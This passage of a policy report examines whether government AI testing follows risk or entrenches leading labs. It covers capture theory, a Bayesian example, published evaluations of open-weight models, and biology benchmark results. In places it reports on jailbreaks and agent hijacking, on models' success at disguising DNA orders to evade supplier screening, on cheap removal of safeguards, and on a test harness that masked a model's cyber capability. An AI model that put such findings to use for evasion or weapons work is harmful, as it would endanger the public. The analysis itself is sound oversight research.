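Each of these routes could operate without anyone planning it. The strong version of the entrenchment explanation is that companies or officials keep testing concentrated because they want to hold competitors back. The weak version is only that concentrated testing has that effect, whether or not anyone intends it.

Showing intent requires evidence of how people made the decisions. Messages in which a lab asked CAISI to leave out a competitor would be enough, as would minutes showing that officials preferred familiar companies for commercial reasons. It would be weaker evidence if testers had time to spare and still turned away a willing developer with a capable model. Public support for testing, such as Amodei's July 2026 call for "mandatory safety testing", proves nothing either way, because a sincere company and a scheming one would both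 express it.

Sacks and LeCun both allege intent, but neither seems to have produced a record of this kind about government testing. Gold reports that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued the administration in September for the White House framework and the legal reasoning behind it. The suit may bring some documents to light, but they would concern cybersecurity reviews, so they might contain little about how CAISI chooses partners for weapons testing.

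Officials' behaviour in 2026 also makes it hard to believe that they deliberately planned to protect Anthropic. In March the White House banned the company's models from military use, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. In June the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The government also pressed Meta to join the testing, which suggests it wasn't trying to keep other companies out, although Meta was already well established.

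The weak version of the argument, which the coalition makes in its letter, doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Its supporters would have to show that untested developers lose customers, investors or contracts, or pay more to meet a standard, and that broader testing would have reduced this harm. It would not be enough to show that tested firms do better than untested ones, because OpenAI and Google had more money, computing power and customers than most competitors before any government tested their models, and testers chose them partly because they were ahead.

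### Who bears the cost of a voluntary test

Defenders of the present arrangement reply that a voluntary test burdens only the firms that take it. The tested lab gives up staff time, lets outsiders see an unreleased product and risks an unwelcome finding. In the invented example, if only the established lab pays the $5 million, the newcomer's costs and prices stay the same, so the established lab cannot raise its own price and loses the $5 million. Salop and Scheffman's mechanism fails here because no rival's costs have gone up.

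Closeness to the government has other disadvantages. When the Commerce Department issued its June order, Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship and had to block everyone. Five Democratic senators warned in August that such unpredictable decisions push customers towards Chinese open-weight models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. If they are right, government attention to the leading labs helps some of their competitors. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that officials with the power to approve models would probably use it to punish companies they disliked. These examples concern restrictions on release, which a CAISI test does not impose by itself, but they suggest that being known to the government can hurt a lab as well as help it.

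Sacks himself made part of this reply in June, when he said that an "FDA for AI", an approval agency like the one for medicines, could lose the United States its lead over China, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He was claiming that reviews slow down the leaders, which fits his charge of capture only if reviews slow smaller companies down even more.

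The strength of the reply depends partly on the price of testing. Wilson estimated that a high-quality set of tests costs about $235,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model, and concluded that testing was too cheap to cause capture. But the low price also weakens the reply, because even a modest gain in trust or expert advice would make the test worth taking for an established lab.

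The objection does not apply to trust and expert advice, which help the tested firms but need not raise anyone else's costs. Both advantages would largely disappear if any developer could have the test on request, though it is unclear whether CAISI would agree to that. The cybersecurity framework is legally open to firms that officials had not briefed, but it is much less open in practice. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that these firms might stay out because they know too little about it.

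Thresholds built around closed models could protect established labs later, but they don't burden open-weight developers until a law, a government purchaser or a large customer adopts them. If testing became compulsory, outsiders could no longer decline it, but the barrier would then come from the new law and not from the earlier voluntary testing.

Some small firms have seen government testers as allies. More than 20 entrepreneurs and executives signed a letter supporting the AI Safety Institute. Americans for Responsible Innovation publicised the letter, stating that the institute helped start-ups through open science, partnerships and standards. A start-up can use a published test method without an agreement or an invitation, but it doesn't benefit from one that CAISI shares only with five large developers.

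## What evidence could tell the two explanations apart

Both explanations predict that a few large developers will get most of the testing, so this concentration alone does not favour either.

Researchers face a similar problem with drug regulation. George Stigler advised them to infer the purpose of a policy from its effects, especially who gains. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, used a mathematical model to show why this inference is unreliable. The regulator in the model reviews new drugs and can always wait for more data before approving one. More data is worth less when the regulator already knows the company well, so a company that has submitted many drugs tends to get faster decisions, sometimes even with a below-average safety record. This happens even though no company in the model has more political influence than another. Carpenter concludes that the usual evidence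 for capture is "often observationally equivalent" to evidence for other accounts of regulation.

CAISI doesn't approve anything, but familiarity could also affect which models it tests. It already has contacts, legal terms and working methods with OpenAI and Anthropic, so testing another of their models probably takes less preparation than testing a newcomer's for the first time.

Both explanations can also be true at once. Carpenter notes that capture may add to the advantage large firms would have under a neutral regulator. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which proposed rules for the most advanced models, conceded that regulators often need expertise from private companies, and that this could bias the rules towards industry. The leading labs' expertise may therefore improve government testing and also give those labs influence over it.

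Evidence about how testers choose models is relevant only to the strong version of the entrenchment explanation, because the weak version could be true even if testers chose every model based only on how dangerous it was.

### Where the predictions differ

The table uses the strong version of the entrenchment explanation.

| Observation | Prediction if testing follows the risk | Prediction if testing protects established labs |
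|---|---|---|
| An outside developer reaches the level at which testers first examined the leaders' models | Testers examine its model once they have staff free | Testers leave it out even when they have staff free |
| A large firm releases a weak model | Testers skip it or check it briefly | Testers give it a full test anyway |
| A small developer with a capable model asks for a test | Testers accept, or make it wait its turn | Testers refuse or stall, even when they have staff free |
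| Testers get more staff and money | They add capable developers they had not covered | They do more work on the same developers |
| Tested firms lobby for compulsory tests | They accept exemptions for small firms with weak models | They want those small firms to bear the cost too |
| Testing affects release dates | Tested firms release later when testers find a problem | Tested firms lose no time, or reach the market sooner than untested ones |

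A defender of the present priorities could dispute the prediction about outside developers. Once testers have measured one model at a given capability level, they have a fair idea of what the next model at that level can do. But they know much less about its safeguards, and if it is open-weight, its developer cannot withdraw it after a bad result. So the risk explanation still predicts some testing of later models, though perhaps less than the first one received.

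A full test of a weak model isn't necessarily favouritism, since even a modest update can have faulty safeguards, as GPT-6.2 Astra did. Favouritism would be more likely if testers regularly examined minor updates from large firms while more capable models from other developers waited.

If a small developer asked the government to test its model, the response would be especially informative because the developer would have already consented. A refusal could reflect a shortage of staff, but a shortage would not explain it if testers spent the same weeks on a weaker model from an established lab.

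How testers use extra capacity is harder to interpret. Testers who follow the risk might spend new money on slow studies with human volunteers rather than on testing more developers. The prediction is clearer if developers with equally capable models are still waiting for a first test.

Only the details of a company's lobbying help tell the two explanations apart. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. General support like this is weaker evidence of a company's motive than the size of the exemptions it would accept in a compulsory testing scheme.

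Release dates are hard to interpret because, as in Carpenter's model, a neutral tester may also work faster with firms it knows. Carpenter suggests comparing companies that have made similar numbers of past submissions. If large firms' advantage shrinks or disappears in that comparison, familiarity is the better explanation. Drug regulators handle enough applications to make this comparison, but CAISI has announced early-access agreements with only five developers.

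### Consent and national rivalry

The need for developers' consent could also produce much of the same pattern. A developer that declines early testing goes untested, which outsiders can mistake for exclusion. Consent can also make testing appear to follow the risk. The firms most willing to cooperate may be those that already employ specialists in dangerous capabilities, and these are mostly frontier firms. Testing would then focus on the developers with the most dangerous models even if the testers had never ranked developers by risk.

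Tests that don't need a developer's permission help separate consent from the other causes. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the GAO used survey and web-traffic data to choose these widely used American services. The scenarios involved an explosive device and an attack on the electrical grid, so they were not weapons tests of the kind CAISI runs. But the developers of all four services also have agreements with CAISI, whose list of five developers adds only Microsoft. The GAO arrived at nearly the same list by choosing popular services, without considering who was most dangerous or who would cooperate.

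Open-weight models offer a better comparison because testers can run the whole model themselves. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model and ran it on its own servers. It judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, with overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. The assessment tested the model's safeguards with a set of sensitive biological questions, scoring the answers on "compliance and detail, not accuracy". CAISI published no test of how well GLM-5.2 could help with biological weapons, and a lack of consent cannot explain that gap.

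The other cause is national rivalry, because governments also test foreign models to measure a competitor. The GLM-5.2 assessment compares American and Chinese models over time and includes scores in mathematics and software engineering. It also gives Z.ai's stock market value and its 2025 revenue of $105 million, figures that a tester interested only in weapons would have little use for. These details fit the interest in international AI competition that NIST expressed when it announced the May agreements.

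Rivalry between the US and China can produce evidence that seems to support both explanations. Testing a capable Chinese model seems to show that testers follow capability wherever it appears. But the published results may also be good publicity for American labs, even if they are correct. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged behind the leading American models and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the models it was compared with.

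Comparing how testers treat outsiders from different countries would help. If a Chinese company, a French company and an American start-up released equally capable open-weight models with similar safeguards, testers who follow the risk would examine all three for weapons capability. Testers concerned with rivalry with China would start with the Chinese model and also measure its general performance. Testing only the Chinese model could reflect either that rivalry or a wish to protect established labs. The start-up could help distinguish between these motives by asking for a test, because rivalry with China gives officials no reason to refuse an American company.

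### How much one missing test should change the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It multiplies the starting odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the evidence's probability under each. The hypotheses must exclude each other, so take these two:

- **Danger alone:** testers choose models only by danger and by the staff they have available.
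- **Protection:** a wish to protect established labs also influences the choice.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely at first, and we then learn for certain that a capable open-weight model was not tested for biological capabilities. If testing protects the leading labs, the chance of this is 90%. If testing follows risk alone and testers have staff to spare, the chance is only 30%. The missing test is three times as likely if testing protects the labs, so the probability of that explanation rises from 50% to 75%.

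Now suppose testers are so short of staff that they would probably miss the model anyway. The chance of a missing test rises to 75% under danger alone and stays at 90% under protection. The ratio falls to 1.2, and the probability of protection falls to 55%. The missing test is now weak evidence of protection, because the staff shortage makes it likely under either explanation.

Finding more untested models may not help much. Four such cases would raise the odds to about 2 to 1, a probability of 67%, if each were independent evidence. But a single decision to postpone biological tests of open-weight models could explain all four, in which case the later ones would add very little.

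People can also reasonably start from different odds. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, regulators know less than the industry and a few firms hold most of the resources, and it gives AI tools as a prime example. A reader persuaded by this might start at 2 to 1 in favour of protection. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, argue that when official decisions match an industry's wishes, few researchers have shown that capture is the cause. A reader who shares their caution might start at 4 to 1 against protection. If testers are scarce, the missing test raises the first reader's probability of protection from 67% to 71% and the second's from 20% to 23%.

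### Tests that nobody publishes

The example assumed that everyone knows whether a test took place, but outsiders usually learn of a test only if someone publishes the results. CAISI has published no full list of its evaluations, and some of them may be classified. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments both appeared after the reported order to stop publishing, but neither shows what CAISI left out. For example, CAISI may have tested GLM-5.2's biological capability and kept the results secret.

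The GAO's covert tests show that the public record can be misleading. The GAO ran them in the spring, but its report, dated 16 October, became public only on 18 November. A search of the public record in September would have found no sign of the tests. The detailed findings still do not name the service behind each result.

Suppose the testers in the invented example have staff to spare but keep most tests secret, publishing only one biological test in ten. If danger alone explains the testing, the chance of finding no published test is 93%: the 30% chance that no test took place, plus nine-tenths of the remaining 70%. If testers are protecting the leading labs, the chance is 99%. Finding no published test therefore raises the probability of protection from 50% to only 52%, compared with 75% when everyone could see whether a test had taken place. If testers are also short of staff, the probability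 barely changes.

The problem may be worst for the most dangerous models, because testers have the strongest reason to withhold an alarming result. If a capable open-weight model has no published biological score, testers may have ignored it, which would suggest that testing doesn't follow the risk, or they may have tested it and withheld what they found, which would suggest that it does.

Testers can publish some scores without including hazardous details. FedScoop reports that Scale AI, which built its chemistry questions with CAISI, found that models generally answered about 50% correctly and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Scores like these make it easier to compare developers, but readers can't use them to determine which models the government has tested in secret or why it chose those models.

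Secrecy makes some of the predictions much harder to check than others. Only the testers know the full list of models they examined and how they spent any new money. Release dates and companies' statements about compulsory testing are public, though their private lobbying is not. A small developer that CAISI had turned away could say so, but it would have a reason to keep quiet if it still hoped for an agreement.

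## What governments have tested in open-weight models, and what they have not

Governments test open-weight models, including those of companies they have no agreement with. Since September 2025, CAISI has published evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. UK AISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute have tested some of the same models. Most of the results concern hacking, programming, mathematics or general science. CAISI has published a test of the biology safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but no government is known to have published a measurement of how much an open-weight model could help someone make a biological weapon.

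### The published record

CAISI's September 2025 report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). Commerce Secretary Lutnick called it an "evaluation of American vs. adversary AI", quoted in Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. CAISI has since reported on new Chinese models soon after their release. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking came out 36 days after Moonshot released the model, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with UK AISI, followed Kimi K3's release by seven days.

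UK AISI also compared open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The comparison covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the institute chose because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release. Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. CAISI published an assessment of its cyber capabilities on 17 September, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues note in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), an analysis from Anthropic. Japan's institute reported on both GLM models in October, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

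| Model and developer | Published | Testing body | Subjects | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | CAISI | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, agent hijacking, censorship | No biological score among those CAISI later reprinted |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | CAISI | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, censorship | No test reported |
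| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | CAISI | Cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics | No test reported |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, agent hijacking, safeguards | Safeguards only |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mid-2026 | UK AISI | Cyber | No test reported |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Cyber | No test reported |
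| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | September 2026 | CAISI | Cyber | No test reported |
| GLM-5.2, then GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | Cyber | No test reported |

The table lists the models each report was about, but CAISI has tested others as comparisons. It compared GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in its safeguard tests. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was one of the four American models in the 2025 DeepSeek report. CAISI's scale of overall capability draws on results from 35 models, far more than it has written reports about.

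### The assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is the most detailed on biology. CAISI ran its own copy of the model, so Z.ai could neither refuse the test nor see the questions. The copy was a compressed version, apparently the same one Z.ai offers its customers. To check that its set-up hadn't weakened the model, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's reported scores on two benchmarks.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's cyber capability, its safeguards and its resistance to hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Z.ai had published no benchmark results on any of the three. CAISI found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but refused none of the ten exercises in developing working attacks on software. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded.

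CAISI keeps the questions in the biological test private. AI graders judged whether each answer fully complied with the request, and a second measure counted the relevant keywords in it. Neither measured accuracy, so a model could score highly while giving advice that would fail in a laboratory.

GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models tested. Its answers contained more relevant detail than the American models' answers. CAISI also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. The publicly available ones often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

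The American models had an advantage in this comparison. CAISI tested them as the public receives them, including any filters their developers run around them. GLM-5.2 had only its trained refusals, because people who download it get no other safeguards. The comparison fairly reflects what an ordinary user would encounter, but it doesn't show whether Z.ai's refusal training was worse than the American developers'.

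CAISI describes its results as only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, because users can remove an open-weight model's refusals. Once the refusals are gone, the danger depends on the information the model can provide, which the biological test did not measure.

General science benchmarks are the closest published substitute. GPQA Diamond has multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts can answer and most other people cannot. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on it, compared with 90.9% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in the same three subjects, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, Opus 4.8 scored 79.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 79.0%. CAISI gives margins of about three points for the FrontierScience scores, so the differences on that benchmark could be due to chance.

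The gap in cyber capability was much wider. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. A model can therefore almost match the leaders on science questions while trailing well behind them in cyber capability. But several models score above 90% on GPQA, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. The science benchmarks also mix biology with other subjects and include no questions about weapons, so GLM-5.2's scores on them are a reason to test its biological capability but cannot replace that test.

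### How far behind the testers place these models

A capability lag is the time between a leading model reaching a level of performance and a following model reaching it. To measure it, CAISI first puts all models on one scale, using a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

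p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI then converts abilities into points on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving any task by ten.

DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 800 points on this scale and GPT-5.5 has 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performs similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

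| Model | What the test measured | Testing body | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall capability | CAISI | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Open-weight models of January to September 2025 | Cyber | UK AISI | Not named | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | UK AISI | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
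| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | UK AISI | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | UK AISI | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | CAISI | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |

CAISI's overall estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro gives equal weight to five fields, including natural science. In that field, the model scored 74% on FrontierScience and 90% on GPQA Diamond, almost the same as Opus 4.6, which was then about two months old. On the cyber benchmark it scored 32%, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6. Someone who applied the eight-month lag to biology could therefore overestimate the time left to prepare.

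The choice of benchmarks also affects the estimate of the overall lag. DeepSeek's own results suggested that its model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would mean a lag of about two months. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have seen, so its estimate is probably more reliable, although a government office that measures foreign competitors also has a stake in the result.

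The US government estimates that GLM-5.3 lags by about four months in cyber capability, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months on its own cyber index, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Anthropic found a much smaller gap on one measure, with GLM-5.3 producing working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so the government and Epoch figures deserve more weight.

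In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, the model completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The assessment does not give the lag in months. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access to the network. The simulated network had no active defenders, so it was easier to attack than many real networks.

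Small mistakes in a test can hide a dangerous capability. When Japan's institute first ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the model scored 0.61 out of 16, well below its predecessor. In 32 of the 41 tasks, it had never submitted its work for scoring. The testers changed three settings that controlled how the model received its earlier reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34, above both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's figure was about 9.8, but CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese testers generally allowed one. The institute warned that failing to find a capability under one set of conditions does not mean the model lacks it, 日本時事新聞 reports.

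UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Supporters of frontier-first testing apply the same reasoning to biology. But UK AISI says its cyber results support no conclusions about other capabilities, and neither government has published an estimate of the lag for biology. Officials who rely on frontier models for early warning have therefore given the public no way to judge how early that warning would be.

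### Models missing from the reports

No report in the table is about a model from Mistral, Meta or Nvidia, but governments may still have tested these companies' models. Some may be among the 35 models on CAISI's scale, and other tests may be secret or part of the government's own purchasing. UK AISI also had an innocent reason to leave them out of its comparison, which covered only candidates for the most cyber-capable open-weight model. A Western model well behind the Chinese leaders would not have qualified.

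This explanation fits OpenAI's gpt-oss less well. On CAISI's two cyber benchmarks in late 2025, gpt-oss scored 42.2% and 49.5%, while DeepSeek V3.1 scored 36.7% and 40.0%. A month after release, it also had more than 20 times as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, according to CAISI. Yet CAISI devoted a report to each of the two Chinese developers and included gpt-oss only as a comparison. gpt-oss did score lower than the Chinese models on GPQA, and CAISI may have examined it separately under the agreement with OpenAI. But on cyber capability and popularity alone, it was at least as good a subject for a report.

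Governments have used small models mainly for price comparisons. CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 mini, which are both closed, to judge whether DeepSeek's were good value. CAISI can learn little from price about whether a small model that runs on ordinary equipment could help with a weapon.

Biological design tools would need different tests. A model trained on genomes or proteins can't answer mathematics questions or repair software, so CAISI could not place it on its capability scale. Testers would have to measure what it can design and judge whether the designs would work, which may require laboratory experiments. None of the reports in the table describes such tests, though, as with the Western models, another part of government may have run them.

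Evaluators outside government also leave gaps in testing open-weight models. In a RAND paper, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluation practices suit closed models and fail to account for the distinct risks of open-weight ones. They reviewed how evaluators had examined 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four practices they propose, and most met none.

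CAISI's biological test of GLM-5.2 is an example of the mismatch the RAND review warns about, since it concentrated on refusals that users can remove. But the review covers evaluation in general and doesn't count government or biological tests. A model family could therefore fail the review's standard after a government had tested it for weapons risk, or pass without any such test. The review's result suggests that good practice is rare across the field, which makes it harder to read government testers' omissions as favouritism.

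### What the choice of models and subjects suggests

CAISI examined each of the leading models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot within weeks, though it had no agreement with any of the three companies. These published tests count against the idea that governments examine only the companies they have agreements with. CAISI also published results unwelcome to American developers, such as the finding that GLM-5.2 closely matched Opus 4.8 on science questions.

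The choice of countries is more suspicious, because every model that was the main subject of a CAISI report came from China. This is partly because Chinese companies made the strongest open-weight models for much of the period, but national rivalry probably explains some of the rest. CAISI measured how closely Kimi K2 Thinking followed Chinese Communist Party positions in four languages, but its report on the model included no test of biological misuse.

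Governments had good reasons to concentrate on cyber in 2026. In April, UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and international warnings followed. Cyber tests are also easy to automate. Japan's institute ran all 41 ExploitBench tasks on GLM-5.3 in about 74 hours, at an estimated cost of $679. But ease of automation doesn't explain the lack of a simple biological question set with graded answers, which testers could run in much the same way.

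Open-weight models are also now more capable than the earlier models that governments tested for biological capability. GLM-5.2 performs at the level of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released a year after the joint American and British tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Even Kimi K2 Thinking scored 83.8% on GPQA, compared with 78.8% for Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had introduced its stricter biological safeguards six months earlier. Opus 4 was better at cyber and software tasks, and a GPQA score is weak evidence of whether a model can help with weapons, but the result would have given testers who followed the risk enough reason to check.

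Governments may have tested the biological capabilities of open-weight models in secret. CAISI has published no biological capability results for closed models since 2024 either, so the missing results for open-weight models are not a sign of different treatment. The public record therefore gives only weak support to the claim that testers neglected open-weight models to protect established labs, and no better support to the claim that they checked the biological danger wherever capability had spread.

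The assessment of Kimi K3 is the hardest to reconcile with the risk explanation. UK AISI and CAISI published it four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights, when a serious finding could still have led the company to delay. They called the work preliminary and said the way Moonshot hosted the model had limited them to a selection of cyber tests. A set of biology questions would probably have been easier to run than a 32-step attack on a simulated network, but the testers have not reported running one. If they didn't, they missed a rare chance to check for biological danger before anyone could download the model.

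## How close untested models come in biology

Private testers and developers have run open-weight models through biology tests of a kind that no government has published. If only the labs that governments test early had dangerous capabilities, other developers' models should score far below theirs. The best open-weight models do trail the leading labs' models on several of these tests, but they already outscore human experts.

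In a RAND interview of October 2026, Steph Guerra, who now leads its work on AI and biotechnology, said that several open-weight models her team had recently studied had capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. The team also found that removing the models' safeguards was easy and cheap. Guerra did not name the models, describe the tests or give scores, so "quite comparable" could mean level with the leaders or some months behind them. Other published results give a better idea of the gap.

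### Knowledge of laboratory biology

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains the broadest recent comparison of open-weight models. It compares Beam, the American developer's first open-weight model, with 12 others. NIST has not announced an agreement with Reflection, and the report's headings on outside assessments before release name two private firms but no government tester.

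Reflection used four sets of questions from SecureBio. In three of them, each question lists several statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks all the correct ones and no wrong ones. The fourth, World-Class Biology, asks for written answers, which three AI models graded.

| Test | Subject | Human experts | Best open-weight model | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | Faults in virology experiments | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% | 52.0% |
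| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | Beam, 61.0% | 61.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% | 48.5% |
| World-Class Biology | Research problems that need rare expertise | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% | 37.9% |

All 13 models beat the experts' score on the pathogen test, and the top five were within one point of each other. The experts had an advantage because they answered only questions chosen to suit their own fields, while the models answered all of them. Reflection's report that Beam came first on this test is more believable because the company had a commercial reason to show that Beam was no more dangerous than its competitors.

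Reflection tested no closed models, so comparing its results with the leaders requires another source. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with its biological filters off, and found it at or near the top of the closed and open-weight models on every knowledge test. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the later model scored 68% on World-Class Biology, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. So GPT-5.5 scored about 59%, 11 points above the best open-weight score Reflection reported in November. If the scores are comparable, open-weight models are more than six months behind on this test. But Reflection chose its own graders and capped the length of answers, and either choice could have moved its scores by several points.

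The gap has been much smaller on practical knowledge. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test when it came out in 2025, while expert virologists averaged 22.1%. That August, OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b on biological troubleshooting and the know-how that scientists usually learn in the lab. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model, and that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

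OpenAI's gpt-oss was further behind in general capability. It scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, slightly below o3-mini, a closed model then six months old. A lag in general capability can therefore overstate the lag in a particular part of biology. The troubleshooting test may also have been poor at separating strong models, since the best open and closed models all scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

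### Practical tasks on a computer

Answering questions is easier than carrying out a piece of work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks that take several steps and require software. The models had to design DNA fragments that fit together, disguise a DNA sequence from the checks that suppliers run on orders, and program a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. Biologists who could write code attempted the same tasks, with up to five hours for each. The table shows five of the models.

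| Model | Released | Fragment design | Evading order checks | Laboratory robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, average | – | 33% | 22% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (closed) | May 2025 | 96% | 39% | 51% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5 (open-weight) | February 2026 | 76% | 57% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (closed) | February 2026 | 94% | 78% | 100% |
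| GPT-5.4 (closed) | March 2026 | 91% | Refused | 73% |

Gemini beat both open-weight models on every task. Kimi K2.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4, which was about eight months older, on two tasks but did far worse on the third. So the lag can vary widely even between tasks in the same piece of laboratory work.

GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's two newest models in the study refused every attempt at the evasion task, the most worrying of the three tasks. The open-weight models rarely refused anything. An ordinary user would therefore have got more help with evasion from Kimi K2.5 than from GPT-5.4, however capable GPT-5.4 was.

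The human scores are probably too low. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, biologists would normally design DNA with dedicated software, and some lost marks through coding errors. The averages are also imprecise, because nine to thirteen people completed each task.

Reflection's newer results suggest that open-weight models have since caught up on fragment design. GLM-5.2 and two others solved the task in every attempt that counted. In the earlier study, only Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score, which excludes the more than half of its attempts that it refused. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four months later. On the evasion task, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, scored 46.2%, but Reflection used AI graders for that task, so the figure can't be compared with Gemini's 78%.

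### Willingness to answer

The widest differences are in what models refuse. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 requests written by specialists. A model should refuse 398 of them when they come from the general public and answer the other 144, which are harmless. The test has no human baseline because it measures safeguards.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives results for 52 models, whose refusal rates on dangerous requests ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. A few closed models refused the most, while no open-weight model refused as many as half. Reflection later used a different set of graders and found higher rates for three open-weight models: 77.1% for Meta's Muse Glimmer, 64.6% for Beam and 61.3% for gpt-oss. None of the other ten open-weight models refused more than 35.9%. All 13 answered at least 97% of the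 harmless requests, so the more cautious ones lost little usefulness.

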